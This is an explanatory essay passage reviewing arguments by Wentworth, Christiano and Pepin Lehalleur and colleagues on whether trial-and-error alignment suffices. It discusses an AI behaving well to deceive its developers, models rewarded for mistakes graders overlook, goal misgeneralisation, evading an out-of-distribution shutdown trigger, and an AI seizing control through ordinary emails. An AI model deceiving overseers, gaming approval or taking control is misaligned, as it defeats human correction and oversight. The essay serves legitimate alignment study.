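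Wentworth explains how the usual cycle of trying a design, finding the faults and fixing them can break down if capabilities jump suddenly or an AI behaves well to deceive its developers. He considers some simpler failures more robust. For example, if an executive rewards programmers for reducing error messages, the programmers may remove the messages and leave the errors. Training on human approval can similarly reward a model for mistakes that people overlook. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that graders may not recognise aligned behaviour, and may prefer a model that tells them what they want to hear.

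Developers can also miss a problem because they do not know what to look for or because it appears too slowly. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works, but nobody thought to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use.

Wentworth considers the objection that organisations have always hidden problems and humanity has survived. He replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century capabilities. Gradualists can point to many failures that people noticed and corrected, but none of these cases involved a first failure that would have left people unable to correct it.

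### Christiano's claim about malign failures

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, distinguishes two ways an AI can fail in an unfamiliar situation. In a benign failure it loses competence and performs badly, while in a malign failure it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. He argues that a malign failure has to use abilities that were in use during training, because training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training data.

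The online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* proposes a stronger version of this claim, that an AI too far from its training data to stay aligned would also be too far from it to act intelligently. If so, a takeover would be unlikely, because the AI would lose the skills it needed along with its alignment.

The best reply is goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe as the competent pursuit of an undesired goal that gave good results in training. They report that it can occur even when the developers specified the goal correctly. Suppose a warehouse robot trains in buildings where the parcel it has to fetch is always beside the exit. It may learn to head for the exit, which works in those buildings. In a building with the parcel elsewhere, it would navigate just as skilfully, but to the wrong place.

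One participant in the discussion suggests shutting an AI down whenever its inputs look unlike the training data. Another answers that a factory robot might encounter a new AI-controlled machine whose appearance would not trigger the shutdown but which behaves unlike anything in training. Similarly, an AI agent might get a chance to seize control through a series of ordinary emails and files.

Christiano originally claimed only that the relevant machinery must have been active, not that it must have had the right goal, so these objections do not refute his claim. Researchers might then find that machinery on safe inputs, without giving the AI a real chance to take over. This would get around the second premise, but only if they understood the machinery well enough to know what the AI would do with such a chance.

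### The missing calculation

Researchers do not have that understanding yet, and for powerful AI, ARC's mechanistic estimates are still only a plan. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment requires a theory of how training data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs.

They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to show that even ideal data may lead to the wrong network. Suppose the training data have a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one that fits slightly better. For an idealised Bayesian learner with n examples, the odds in favour of the misaligned solution are approximately

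ln(odds) ≈ Δλ · ln(n) − Δℓ · n

Δλ is the difference in complexity between the solutions, and Δℓ is how much the aligned solution lowers the average error per example. The learner favors the misaligned solution while n/ln(n) is less than Δλ/Δℓ. If Δλ is 100 and Δℓ is 0.001, the learner needs about 1.4 million examples before it favors the aligned one.

Developers train real networks by a different method, though experiments on small transformers have found a similar progression from simpler to more complex solutions. Nobody can use the formula to certify an AGI, because nobody can write down the aligned solution or measure its complexity.

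The commenter on Soares's essay questions whether people need such a detailed theory to trust a network. If researchers disable one part of a network, later parts can often correct the errors without retraining. But the commenter accepts that experience will correct an AI's mistakes about physics, while nothing may correct its mistakes about human values. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues similarly worry that alignment may be more fragile than capability when conditions change. A robust network could then be more dangerous, because it would remain capable after its alignment had failed.

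Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also respond to the view that trial and error will be enough. Early engineers developed steam engines largely by tinkering. As they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents prompted government investigations in Britain and France, and engineers needed a deeper theory of heat to make the engines safe. Gradualists can accept this history, since society survived the accidents and developed the theory afterwards. With an AI that could seize control, engineers might need the theory before the first accident.

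Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite progress in finding interpretable structure inside large language models, but admit that the level of understanding needed for safety may not be achievable. If so, the third premise would remain true, and developers who accept the other two could justify relying only on AI that cannot seize control.
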